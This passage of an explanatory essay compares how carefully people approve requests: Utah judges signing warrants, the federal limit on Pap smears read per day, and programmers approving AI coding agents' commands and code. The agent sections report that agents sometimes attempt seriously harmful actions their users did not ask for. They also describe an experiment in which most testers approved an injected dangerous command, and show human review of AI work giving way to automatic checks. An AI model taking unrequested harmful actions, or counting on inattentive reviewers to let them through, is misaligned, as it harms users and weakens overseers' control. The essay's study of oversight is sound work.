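That defence does not work for the fastest reviews. The researchers found 1,863 warrants that judges had approved within a minute, excluding drink-driving cases and resubmitted requests. The median review in this group took 43 seconds, and the median affidavit contained 438 words of facts. Reading only those facts in 43 seconds would require a speed of more than 600 words per minute.

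One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time, no-knock warrant, which lets police enter without announcing themselves, based on an affidavit of nearly 2,700 words. Another judge spent 39 seconds on a warrant that named no owner or address and authorised police to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". Read literally, it covered any phone matching that description. The researchers thought this error was probably harmless, but a judge who had read the warrant would have noticed it.

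They also found almost no correlation between an affidavit's length and its review time (0.069, where 1 would be a perfect match). De Figueiredo told UConn Today, in *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, that this suggested "a perfunctory reading". But a few files that judges left open for hours may have lowered the correlation. In the table, types of crime with longer affidavits generally get more time. When the researchers controlled for other factors, an extra 600 words added about a minute, which is skimming speed.

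### The judges' objections

In April 2026 the Utah Judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the study had flawed methods and inaccurate data. It said it had raised these problems almost a year before publication, but the researchers had not made the corrections it suggested (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, KSL NewsRadio, 2026). It put the average review at about 12 minutes.

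The average can be 12 minutes when the median is three, for example if a judge decides nine requests in three minutes each and leaves a tenth open for 93 minutes. The researchers' own average was nearly 23 minutes before they removed 17 extreme cases, including one file that was open for 126 days, and about nine minutes afterward. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported the same pattern in earlier Utah data, with an average of about eight minutes even though judges had approved nearly 60% of warrants in under three.

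The complaint about inaccurate data is harder to assess, because the judiciary's statement to KSL did not identify the errors. Some judges had told the researchers that the software sometimes logged them out during a review. If it restarted the clock when they logged back in, some recorded times are too short. The researchers found no sign of this but admitted that their data would probably not reveal it. The judiciary could answer much of the criticism by publishing the median review time from its own records and the share of reviews that took under a minute.

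Judges had made more specific objections earlier. Judge Todd Shaughnessy told The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) that a judge can read a drink-driving form in under 30 seconds. He also said officers sometimes submit as many as 70 affidavits for one crime scene, with only a sentence or two changed, and that he skips to the new part. An officer may have phoned the judge beforehand to explain the case.

These points explain some of the fast reviews but not the general speed. Excluding drink-driving warrants raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds, and excluding resubmitted requests raised it by three seconds. Removing affidavits that were nearly identical to others lowered it slightly. The timestamps do not record phone calls, but judges told the researchers that they seldom spoke to the officer before deciding.

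Prosecutors check some affidavits before a judge sees them, which might justify a quicker look by the judge. In Utah the officer generally decides whether to ask for this check, Miguel de Figueiredo said in *Episode 30* (2026) of Proof Over Precedent, a Harvard Law School podcast. If judges relied on the check, they should approve these affidavits faster, but the researchers found no significant difference in speed. A prosecutor is also not neutral, so the check cannot replace the judge's review.

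The best defence of the judges is that officers submit only strong requests, since they gain nothing from a refusal and soon learn what judges will accept. The researchers agree that this may explain much of the approval rate. But it doesn't explain why some judges approved nearly all requests while others in the same district approved less than 80%. Several officers said they often held a request back until a more favourable judge came on duty. If they do this with their weaker requests, lenient judges see more of those, and judges differ in strictness even more than their approval rates suggest.

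### What a 98% approval rate can prove

A high approval rate alone does not prove that nobody reviewed the requests. Suppose two courts each receive 1,000 warrant requests. In the first, officers submit 980 sound requests and 20 bad ones, and the judge reads everything and refuses the 20 bad ones. In the second, officers are less careful and submit 900 sound requests and 100 bad ones, and the judge glances at each and refuses only the 20 with obvious gaps. Both courts approve 98%, but the second has authorised 80 searches it should have refused.

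Ralph Gulko, the debt collection lawyer, approved 98.5% of the complaints he saw on the day he sued Daniel Bock, close to the share of warrant applications that Utah's judges approved. He spent four seconds on Bock's file, while the median warrant review took about three minutes. A high approval rate alone therefore doesn't show how carefully people reviewed the requests, and this also applies to approvals of AI agents' actions.

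Review times are better evidence, but mainly that a judge did not read a request. A judge who approved 2,700 words in 46 seconds did not read them all, but a file can stay open for an hour without anyone reading it. The researchers also point out that denials took a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds, more than twice as long as approvals. They would expect denials to be quicker if judges were looking for faults, since one missing element is enough for a denial, so they infer that judges start out expecting to approve. This is weak evidence of bias, because a judge who denies a request also has to give a reason, and doubtful cases take longer. The longer times do suggest that judges examine some requests seriously.

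The researchers reread 231 approved warrants chosen at random, which is the most direct test of the judges' review, and found several with little or no basis for the search. In one case, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat, and a judge let them take DNA from two people without any explanation of what it would prove. The researchers judged most of the warrants to be justified but did not report how many were not. That number would be a better measure of the quality of review than the approval rate.

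Steven Burton, a defence lawyer, told the Tribune that a judge who approves a sound request without reading it carefully is right only "by coincidence". The foreclosure signers were also right only by coincidence when an affidavit they had not checked was accurate.

In 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, killed Breonna Taylor in her home during a raid. The judge who approved the warrant had reportedly signed it and four other no-knock warrants in 12 minutes. Investigators later found that officers had lied to obtain it. A judge who took more time might have noticed how little evidence there was for entering without warning, but could not have detected every lie from the affidavit alone.

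### Busy judges were not faster

The number of warrants per judge does not explain the speed of review in Utah. Over the study period, judges in the Fourth District reviewed an average of 419 warrants each, while those in the rural Seventh District reviewed 112. The median approval took around 2 minutes 50 seconds in both. The fastest district, the Second, fell between them at 262 per judge.

Eight districts are too few for a firm conclusion, and a judge's total over three years does not show how many requests arrived on a particular night. A judge on call also handles arrest warrants, bail and protective orders. Review times vary much more between individual judges than between districts. In the Third District, the slowest judge's median time was nine or ten times the fastest's. Judges also spent about 13 seconds less per warrant for each year on the bench, which could reflect skill, boredom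 or both.

The online system probably didn't cause the speed either. Long before it existed, Richard Van Duizend and others observed 84 warrant proceedings for a 1985 study, and the median one took 2 minutes 12 seconds.

Utah's judges could spend more time reviewing each warrant request. In 2019 officers submitted about 37 requests a day, or some 13,300 a year. Spending 15 minutes on each would take about 3,300 hours a year, the work of little more than two full-time judges, and Utah has about 150 judges who can review warrants. However, requests had been growing by about 16% a year, partly because the online system makes them easier to submit. At that rate, the hours needed would double in less than five years.

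Judges have other reasons to be quick. No one on the other side complains when they approve a request, but a refusal may annoy an officer they will deal with again. They also seldom learn whether a search found anything, so judges who approve too many requests get little feedback.

### Audits, highlighted passages and specialist judges

The researchers oppose a minimum review time, because it would delay the police without making judges read. They prefer random audits. Another judge could review an hour's decisions as they happen, or a group that includes defence lawyers could reread old ones. Their evidence that audits work comes mainly from research on taxpayers, not judges. They also suggest showing judges their own review times and the results of the searches they approved. Judges they spoke to were shocked that any review took less than a minute.

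They also suggest that defence lawyers use the timestamps when challenging a warrant. A fast approval might persuade a court to look more closely at the warrant, though it would not make it invalid.

In 2019 the Libertas Institute, a libertarian-leaning think tank in Utah, and the state's association of criminal defence lawyers wanted a law requiring judges to highlight, copy or write down the part of an affidavit that established probable cause. Shaughnessy called the idea "a solution in search of a problem". The requirement would be more useful than the extra declarations that New York demanded from foreclosure lawyers, because an auditor could check whether the chosen passage supported the search. At two minutes a warrant, it would take Utah's judges about 440 hours a year. It would be less useful if software suggested the passage.

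The researchers also propose spending more on judges and hiring specialists who only review warrants and similar requests. Staffing one statewide desk day and night would take about six people, each working 1,500 hours a year. At 15 minutes a request, the desk would have about nine hours of reading every 24 hours, which leaves time for more requests and for longer reviews of requests for no-knock raids.

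## The legal limit on how many Pap smears one person may read in a day

A federal rule limits how many Pap smears one person may read in a day, whereas no law stops a Utah judge from approving a search warrant in 43 seconds. In a Pap smear, a doctor or nurse takes cells from a woman's cervix, and a laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist examines them under a microscope for cancer or the changes that precede it. If the cytotechnologist sees nothing wrong, the laboratory can report a normal result without a doctor looking at the slide. A missed abnormality may go unnoticed until the woman's next test or until she has symptoms.

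### Paid by the slide

In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on "Pap mills", cheap laboratories whose readers had an incentive to rush. According to a summary by IRE, an association of investigative journalists, the reporting found that about one in four cases of cancer went undetected. The Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests* reports that laboratories used the test to attract other business from doctors, and that some charged as little as $1 for it. In Paxton's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (2010), the pathologist Ann Moriarty says that before 1988 some laboratories paid by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. A reader who examines 200 slides in eight hours has 2.4 minutes for each.

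California already had a limit, but it restricted only the laboratories. The Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears* reported in 1988 that a laboratory could not ask a cytotechnologist to read more than 75 slides a day, but the cytotechnologist could volunteer to read more, so many laboratories paid by the slide. Other laboratories could do nothing about cytotechnologists who had a second job. The president of the state's cytotechnologists' association estimated that about 150 people in the Los Angeles area worked two jobs and averaged 150 to 250 slides a day.

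Supervisors at one laboratory, Cancer Screening Services, reread a tenth of the slides that each person had judged normal. They found that 5% to 6% of these were not normal.

Review by a doctor did not always help. CAP Today, a pathologists' magazine, describes a pathologist who reviewed every smear with inflammation, including one from a Ms Kelsy in 1986. A court later concluded that he had checked only the inflammation and had not looked for abnormal cells. In 1987 her doctors found invasive cancer, and she died in 1988.

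Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments that year. According to Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993), Congress was responding to several such deaths among women whose smears had gone to high-volume laboratories. The main professional societies opposed the law and wanted the government to require unaccredited laboratories to seek accreditation instead.

### What the rule requires

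The current federal rule, in the eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, combines several controls:

- Nobody may read more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting every employer, or read those 100 in less than an eight-hour day. Someone who reads for four hours may read 50.
- A supervisor must set a personal limit for each reader, based on accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months.
- A senior reader must re-read at least 10% of the cases that readers called normal, including some from high-risk patients, before the laboratory reports them.
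- The laboratory must record how many slides each person read and how many hours it took.

A technical supervisor, normally a pathologist, must also confirm each abnormal smear, and whoever does that review must be the one who signs the report. Readers must pass proficiency tests as well.

The limit sets a minimum for t, the review time per item in the capacity formula. At 100 slides in an eight-hour day, a reader has an average of 4.8 minutes for each. With this minimum, more slides require more readers. Cancer Screening Services processed 855,000 smears in 1987, or 3,420 per working day. If each reader examined 200 slides a day, it would have needed 18 readers. At 100 slides each, it would have needed 35, or 69 if its volume had doubled. Re-reading a tenth of the normal slides would add about three people to the 35.

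In practice the laboratory would need more readers because, as Moriarty points out, cytotechnologists rarely read for more than seven hours a day. At six and a half hours, the limit is 81 slides per reader and the laboratory would need 43 readers.

The cap also weakens the effect of piece rates. A reader paid by the slide can earn at most 100 fees a day, however fast she works, and a second job does not raise that maximum because the limit applies to her combined total at both employers.

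The rule counts slides and hours, but not how carefully the reader examines each slide. A reader who finishes 100 slides in five hours but records eight hours has complied on paper. The rule also forbids laboratories to use the limit as a target, but that is hard to enforce because a laboratory that does so can still stay within the limit.

### Whether 100 a day is too many

The limit has little science behind it. In *Cytology Workload Issues*, a presentation for the Food and Drug Administration, Gutierrez (2016) attributes it to expert consensus. Moriarty said recent studies had found that readers miss more as they read more slides. She argued that if a laboratory wanted to catch 95% of abnormal slides and its readers could do so only at 40 slides a day, it should set its limit at 40.

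Gutierrez also reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) timed 102 cytotechnologists. Their median time for a full reading by microscope was consistent with a limit of about 100 slides a day. Regulators might have to lower the limit if they based it on the 75th percentile instead, to leave enough time for slower readings. The study cannot settle what the limit should be, because people who work under a limit of 100 may pace themselves to reach it.

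In a more recent comparison, *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep Pap test screening*, cytologists took an average of 7.1 minutes per slide with a microscope. At that speed, a person could read 67 slides in eight hours. Readers in a study may take more care than usual, but 67 is far below the legal limit of 100.

Some states have set lower limits. California allows 80 slides a day. New York also allows 80 for Pap smears, although a laboratory director can approve up to 96 for an experienced, accurate reader. In August 2026 the state proposed raising the limit to 100, according to the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026). The draft would require eight hours of actual reading for those 100 slides and end the 96-slide exception.

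### Whether readers missed fewer cancers

No one seems to have compared error rates before and after the law in a way that isolates its effect. The closest study is a simulation, *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA '88)*, which estimates that reducing the share of abnormal smears that laboratories miss from 15% to 5% would prevent 66 invasive cancers per 100,000 women screened. The simulation does not test whether the law improved reading. It also assumes that the law would not make the test too expensive for some women, as opponents had warned it would.

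Moriarty believes it did, and credits workload limits, re-reading and the checking of old slides more than the proficiency tests, which she said had mostly made people better at taking the tests. Her view is informed, but laboratories made other major changes in the same years. By 2010 well over 90% of US smears used a liquid method that spreads the cells differently, and many laboratories had added a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. In a public comment to federal advisers, Gill (2012) wrote that no definitive annual figures exist for fatal misreadings, partly because doctors tend not to tell patients about them.

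Re-reading 10% of the slides reported as normal, like a doctor's review of a sample of charts, catches few of the missed cases and is more useful for judging the reader. Suppose a cytotechnologist reads 12,500 slides in six months and 5% of them are abnormal. If she misses 15% of the abnormal ones, a random tenth of the slides she reported as normal will contain about nine of her errors. If she misses 5%, it will contain about three. That difference is enough to identify a careless reader, but not to rank two good ones.

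Supervisors seldom seem to use this information to lower anyone's limit. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspects laboratories, estimated in 2010 that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists had the maximum as their personal limit. Perhaps nearly all of them were good enough to work at that limit, but some supervisors may have rubber-stamped the six-monthly reassessments.

Enforcement of the 100-slide limit looks stronger. If a reader exceeds it, Bredt said, the laboratory must have someone re-read every slide from that day and prove that this was done before it can pass inspection. A laboratory that lets someone read 120 slides must pay for another 9.6 hours of reading at the legal pace. This penalty is larger than the saving, unlike the fines on engineers and debt collection lawyers.

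Inspectors have to find the excess first, and Bredt had never seen a laboratory catch one itself. He found them with a calculator, and they usually happened because nobody had adjusted the limit for a short day. In March 2024 a *Statement of Deficiencies* (2024) cited one laboratory for failing to set or adjust personal limits properly. A week later another *Statement of Deficiencies* (2024) cited a laboratory for not keeping its records of slides and hours.

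### Counting slides that a machine has looked at

A machine can reduce the work by removing slides from the queue or by making each one quicker to read. In 1998 the manufacturer NeoPath asked the FDA to let its AutoPap device handle up to 25% of slides without a human reading them, according to The Dark Report (1998), a laboratory newsletter. The FDA approved AutoPap for first readings that year. If a machine cleared a quarter of the slides at Cancer Screening Services, the laboratory would need 26 readers instead of 35.

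Later devices shortened the reading. From 2003, Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System picked out 22 small areas of each slide for a person to check. If the reader saw nothing abnormal there, she could call the slide normal, but otherwise she had to examine all of it. According to a CDC presentation, *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (Gagnon, 2012), the FDA initially allowed 200 slides a day on this machine and 170 on a competitor's.

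Under these limits, laboratories did not know how to count a slide that a person had read both ways. Inspectors also found that both machines had trouble with certain abnormal cells. In 2010 the FDA and CMS, the Medicare agency that also inspects laboratories, settled on a formula. The minutes below are calculated from the limit of 100 slides in eight hours.

| How the person reads the slide | Counts as | Average minutes allowed | Most slides in a day |
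|---|---|---|---|
| Selected areas only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 | 200 |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 | 100 |
| Selected areas, then whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 | 66 |

The formula made the machine less valuable to laboratories. If 20% of slides need a full reading after the selected areas, each slide counts as 0.7 on average, so a person may read 142 a day instead of 200. If half need a full reading, the limit is 100 and the machine saves no staff time.

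Some readers objected that a person who has already seen the selected areas reads the rest faster, so the two steps should count as one slide. The formula also gives a reader near her daily limit an incentive to call a slide normal, because sending it for full reading uses three times as much of her allowance.

In November 2011 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended a maximum of 70 slides a day with these machines, and four other professional bodies endorsed it. Members of these groups read the slides, so they know the work but also have an interest in a lower limit.

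In 2016 Gutierrez proposed a personal formula in which software would track how long each reader takes and adjust the value of a slide accordingly. A fast reader would get a higher limit whether she was skilled or hasty, although the values would stay within a fixed range.

### AI systems and the half slide

In January 2024 the FDA authorised Hologic's Genius, the first Pap system built on modern AI. It scans the slide, which can hold 5,000 to 100,000 cells, and shows the reader 30 images of the cells it classifies as most relevant, with 30 more on request. According to Innolitics' *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI algorithm*, a copy of the FDA's summary, the reader must look through the whole gallery and is responsible for the result. She can zoom in on the rest of the slide, and must examine the slide under a microscope if she is unsure.

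Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), the instructions laboratories must follow, counts each AI-assisted reading as half a slide, so one person may read 200 a day, or one every 2.4 minutes over eight hours. The old formula still applies if the person also reads the glass slide.

The FDA based its decision largely on a study of 1,994 slides at four laboratories, each with three teams of one cytologist and one pathologist. The teams correctly identified 81.5% of slides with high-grade changes or cancer with the AI, and 74.0% with a microscope alone. They also raised more false alarms with the AI.

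Most of that gain came from one laboratory, where the figure rose from 54.4% to 83.8%. In the other three together it was 80.7% with the AI and 80.1% without, and at one of them the teams did worse with the AI. The improvement was mostly in grading abnormal slides correctly, not in noticing them. Teams called slides with high-grade changes normal in 23 of 762 readings with each method. They called cancer slides normal in four of 96 readings with the AI and one without, too few to show a difference.

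Two features of the design may have favoured the AI. Every team read the slides by microscope first and with the AI last, so some readers might have remembered unusual slides, though there were at least two weeks between readings. More than a third of the slides were abnormal, because the researchers had recruited fixed numbers of each kind. Abnormal slides are much rarer in ordinary screening, where people are more likely to miss them.

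The FDA also compared the 12 cytologists' speed with their accuracy. Their median time per slide ranged from 46 to 148 seconds, and the slower ones were not noticeably better at finding abnormal slides. With only 12 people in four laboratories, this is weak evidence that speed is harmless. The times do suggest that the limit gives cytologists more time than they usually use, since 11 of the 12 were faster than the 144 seconds per slide that it allows.

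Other studies report different reading times. *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* reports 70.1 seconds, against 138.0 with the older Hologic machine. At 70.1 seconds each, a person could read 200 slides in under four hours, but the law would still require eight. The cytologists who took 7.1 minutes with a microscope in the validation study took 3.8 with the AI, so they could have read only 126 slides in eight hours. The limit therefore sets a useful minimum on review time where readers are fast, but gives no protection where they are slow.

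The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists Genius as the only device in its class and records an April 2026 recall in the middle of the agency's three categories of seriousness. Outside the US, researchers have tested software that could take over more of the work. In *AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists*, the software classified nearly 70% of slides as normal, and cytologists agreed on 98.3% of those. They classified the other 1.7% as mildly abnormal. If laboratories stopped reading the slides that the software had cleared, a limit on slides per person would still apply to the remaining slides, roughly 30%, but people would have less than a third as much work.

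### How many readers remain

Nobody publishes a reliable count of US cytotechnologists over time, and federal employment statistics group them with other laboratory workers. Vacancies are easier to track. About 20% of cytotechnologist posts in California were vacant in 1988. In 1999 ASCP, which certifies cytotechnologists, told the government that 10% of supervisory posts were vacant, down from 12.5% two years earlier (ASCP 1999). Laboratories still complain of shortages, and *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, a study of Genius in daily use, lists rising screening volumes as one cause.

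The profession can have vacancies without growing, because the supply of new readers can fall faster than the amount of work. In 1988 only nine people in California were training for the job.

Laboratories need fewer readers because of changes in screening guidelines as well as automation. Many American women used to have a smear every year. Since 2012 national guidelines have recommended one every three years for most women, or one every five years together with an HPV test for those over 30. Since 2018 they have also accepted an HPV test alone every five years. A laboratory then needs to read a smear only if the test finds the virus.

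The capacity formula can separate these effects for a laboratory like Cancer Screening Services. If 855,000 women each had a yearly smear, the laboratory would need 35 readers at 100 slides a day. It would need 18 if every slide counted as half because of AI, 12 if women had a smear every three years and the laboratory didn't use AI, and six with both changes. If the laboratory kept the three-year interval but tested for HPV first, and one woman in ten had the virus, two people could read the smears without AI.

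These are the largest possible effects, since many women were never screened yearly and laboratories do not apply the guidelines uniformly. But they suggest that the guidelines and the HPV test could remove more reading jobs than the machines. The legal limit could not prevent that, because it caps the number of slides per reader, not the total number of slides. It did stop laboratories from assigning each remaining reader 400 slides a day and cutting even more jobs.

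## Programmers approving what AI agents do and write

An AI coding agent is a program that writes code and runs commands after someone describes the task. People approve its work at two points. While working, the agent pauses before running a command, such as one that deletes a folder, and the user allows or refuses it. When the code is finished, a programmer reviews it before it joins the code that customers use. No law limits how many AI requests a programmer may approve in a day, although a federal rule sets a daily limit for people who examine Pap smears.

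Companies impose these sign-off requirements on themselves, so they can drop them without a change in the law. Several did so in 2026 and published detailed figures on human reviewers to justify it.

### Permission to run a command

Users of Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approved 97% of its requests to run a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39% of the plans it presented for whole tasks.

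Most commands are routine, so the 97% approval rate does not prove that nobody was looking, and neither does the approval rate of Utah's judges. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, but it also has innocent explanations. Only the user knows whether a plan is what they wanted, and they may reject one just to ask for a different version. Judging whether a command is dangerous takes technical knowledge, and the user may be unable to tell from a single line.

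A programmer may have to make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. At 30 seconds each, 200 would take an hour and 40 minutes, and each one interrupts other work. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips approval requests altogether.

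Unlike the doctors who signed orders for strangers' knee braces, these users often had their own files at stake, but that was evidently not enough to keep them reading.

Some programmers may have found a better way to supervise agents than approving each action. dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching the agent and stepping in takes fewer clicks, but the user may notice a harmful command only after it has run.

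### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

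Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

The testers did much worse than the volunteers who searched baggage images for tools. Those volunteers missed 30% of the tools when one image in a hundred contained one, but searching was their only task, whereas the testers were trying to finish a coding task.

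The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have clicked more carelessly than they would at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had already got through 50 requests may simply have been people who click quickly.

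Anthropic was also testing its own product. It reports that business customers who use the automatic check complete about 25% more code changes, so the company benefits if they stop reading requests. Clearly dangerous commands are also easy for an automatic check to catch. Commands that look ordinary but do damage in a particular setting might get past both the software and the person reviewing them.

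Even if programmers at work were four times as careful as the testers, they would refuse 54% of such commands, well short of 89%.

The automatic check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that it allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 5% of the commands that the automatic check allowed, compared with nearly 15% of those it blocked. Adding a human check after the automatic one would therefore have helped very little, at least with people as inattentive as these.

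Anthropic's records of real use show the same pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. These records are weaker evidence because users had mostly chosen their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and because an AI model graded the harm.

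From 14 August the company made the automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. It still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on. Someone who sees three such requests a week may read them properly, but the 17% refusal rate early in a session is not encouraging.

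Willison (2026) accepts that an automatic check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. He would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm. That protection does not depend on anyone's attention, but it rules out some of the work people want agents to do.

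### More code than reviewers can read

Programmers submit finished code as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague usually has to approve before it is merged into the shared code. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, explains that reviewers used to keep up without much planning because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An agent now writes a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph.

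*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that daily merges into Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. If a real review takes ten minutes, the May volume would require about 83 people reviewing for five hours a day, and the September volume more than 1,000.

Osmani cites data from the company Faros AI, which measured 22,000 developers as their teams went from little to heavy use of AI. The number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3%, and the median duration of a review rose by 441.5%. The defect rate per developer rose from 9% to 54%. Teams with disciplined engineering practices did no better than the others. Osmani thinks reviewers could not keep pace, and that nobody decided to stop reviewing.

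Another company, CodeRabbit, compared 470 changes to open-source software and found about 1.7 times as many problems in those that AI had helped to write. Osmani warns that both companies sell tools for this market, and Faros's figures cannot separate the effects of AI from other changes in those teams. The more than fivefold increase in duration may also be due to changes waiting in a queue, not people reading more slowly.

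However, reviewers don't always lack time. The web-hosting company Vercel required a person to approve each of the roughly 400 weekly changes to one large body of code. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) report in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that reviewers approved over half of these changes without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Each reviewer handled only about 13 changes a week, which would take less than four and a half hours at 20 minutes each.

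Some of the quick approvals were probably reasonable, since a change to the colour of a button takes a minute to check. But changes waited an average of 29 hours to be merged. In *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower*, apenwarr (2026) gives a rule of thumb that each layer of approval multiplies the elapsed time by ten, almost all of it spent waiting. By that rule, a fix that takes half an hour to write takes five hours once a colleague has to approve it.

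For the licensing office, the cost of a signature was the signer's pay for the minutes spent reading. Vercel's reviewers had time to spare, but the delay was probably a bigger problem than paying for their time, so the company still had a reason to drop the requirement.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's shopping site suffered several serious outages in early March 2026, including one that blocked checkout for six hours. Internal documents described a "trend of incidents" in which "Gen-AI assisted changes" were one factor, according to a Financial Times report cited in *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes.

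Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and that only one of the incidents involved AI. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon attributed that incident to an engineer who had acted on inaccurate advice, not to faulty code written by AI.

NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems. Engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before releasing it. Both accounts could be true, because the rule applied to everyone who changed those systems and was not specific to AI.

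The reported senior sign-off would quickly have required more review than the capacity formula allows. Suppose a senior engineer approves the work of six juniors who each submit two changes a day. At 15 minutes a change, this takes three hours a day. If agents let each junior submit ten changes a day, it takes 15 hours. Limiting the stricter rule to 335 systems for 90 days reduces the number of changes to review, so reviewers have a better chance of reading what they approve.

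Requiring two reviews may add less than it seems to. If each reviewer independently caught 90% of defects, only one defect in 100 would get past both. But apenwarr, drawing on W. Edwards Deming's work on factory quality, argues that the first inspector relaxes because a second will look, the second assumes that the first did the job, and the people who make the product take less care too. A second reviewer also might not have prevented the incident that Amazon described, because reviewers see the proposed change but may not see the advice behind it unless the engineer has to write down the reasons.

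### Which changes still get a human reader at Anthropic

In March 2026 Anthropic released an automated reviewer that comments on code but cannot approve it, because approval was "still a human call". Anthropic wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that many changes had been getting "skims rather than deep reads". The share of changes at Anthropic that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company began using the reviewer.

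By August, people at Anthropic no longer had to approve every code change. Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that AI now writes about 80% of the code the company merges. Anthropic reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code", and some entire codebases still require a person's approval. For the rest, people check a sample of the automated approvals, with riskier changes more likely to be chosen.

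In October Wang described the rules for the team that makes Claude Code. Software judges the risk of each change and decides whether nobody, one person or two people must approve it, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Some parts of the code always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a critical post by a programmer who writes as paddo (2026), lists billing, the program that installs updates, and the files that control automated testing. Mistakes there could overcharge customers, reach every user's computer or switch off the other checks.

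The team wants most changes to involve at most one human, who can be the author. When an agent wrote the code, the "author" may be the person who told it what to build. Unlike a lawyer who takes a second to sign a brief she wrote herself, that person has not done the work unless they also read the code.

The Anthropic team counts human approvals, human comments and the time that changes wait for a person, and tries to reduce all three as long as reverts (changes undone after merging) and incidents do not rise. The Pap smear rule instead sets a minimum amount of human time and lets the error rate vary. Anthropic's approach makes sense if reverts and incidents measure errors well. Otherwise it will cut review time too far without anyone noticing.

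In November Anthropic began offering customers a similar service. Kobie (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, reports that it lets agents review, fix and approve changes, and that Anthropic warns the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

### Whether tests and easy reversal can replace reading

A company can often undo a software mistake in minutes, but nobody can undo a walkway collapse, and a wrongly foreclosed family may never get its home back. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* relies on this ability to reverse software changes quickly. The company, which makes customer-service software, releases small changes hundreds of times a day, and a merged change reaches customers in 12 minutes on average. If something breaks, the engineers still remember what they changed and can reverse it. More than 19% of Intercom's changes go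 through without a human reviewer.

Vercel tested more carefully than most whether low-risk code changes could skip human review. Software labelled each change low or high risk, and a person still had to approve the high-risk ones. Before starting, the company set limits on reverts and rolled-back releases beyond which it would end the experiment. It reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed. The average time to merge across all changes fell from 29 hours to 10.9.

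Reviewers' workload dropped from 13 changes a week to about five. They raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%, which suggests they used some of the freed time to read more carefully. But they rubber-stamped high-risk changes about as often as before, at around 12%. The company had to roll back one release after it caused an incident. The software had labelled that change high risk, and a person had approved it.

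This is good evidence that human review of trivial changes accomplished little at Vercel. It is weaker evidence about difficult changes, which the company still had people review. Engineers could still ask for a review, so the 513 reviewed changes may have been slightly riskier than the 671 that skipped review.

Anthropic's results cover riskier code. From June to September, merged changes to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of a report on employment at the company, adds that engineers there deleted or reverted agent-written code about as often as human-written code.

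The number of reverts can rise even as the revert rate falls, as happened with the licensing office's missed errors. If merges exactly doubled and the revert rate fell by exactly 40%, the team reverted 20% more changes. The revert rate also includes only mistakes that someone noticed and chose to undo. A team that fixes a fault with another change, as Wang's team sometimes does, records no revert. A flaw that lets one customer read another's files may cause no visible failure for months, and reverting the change then will not undo any disclosure.

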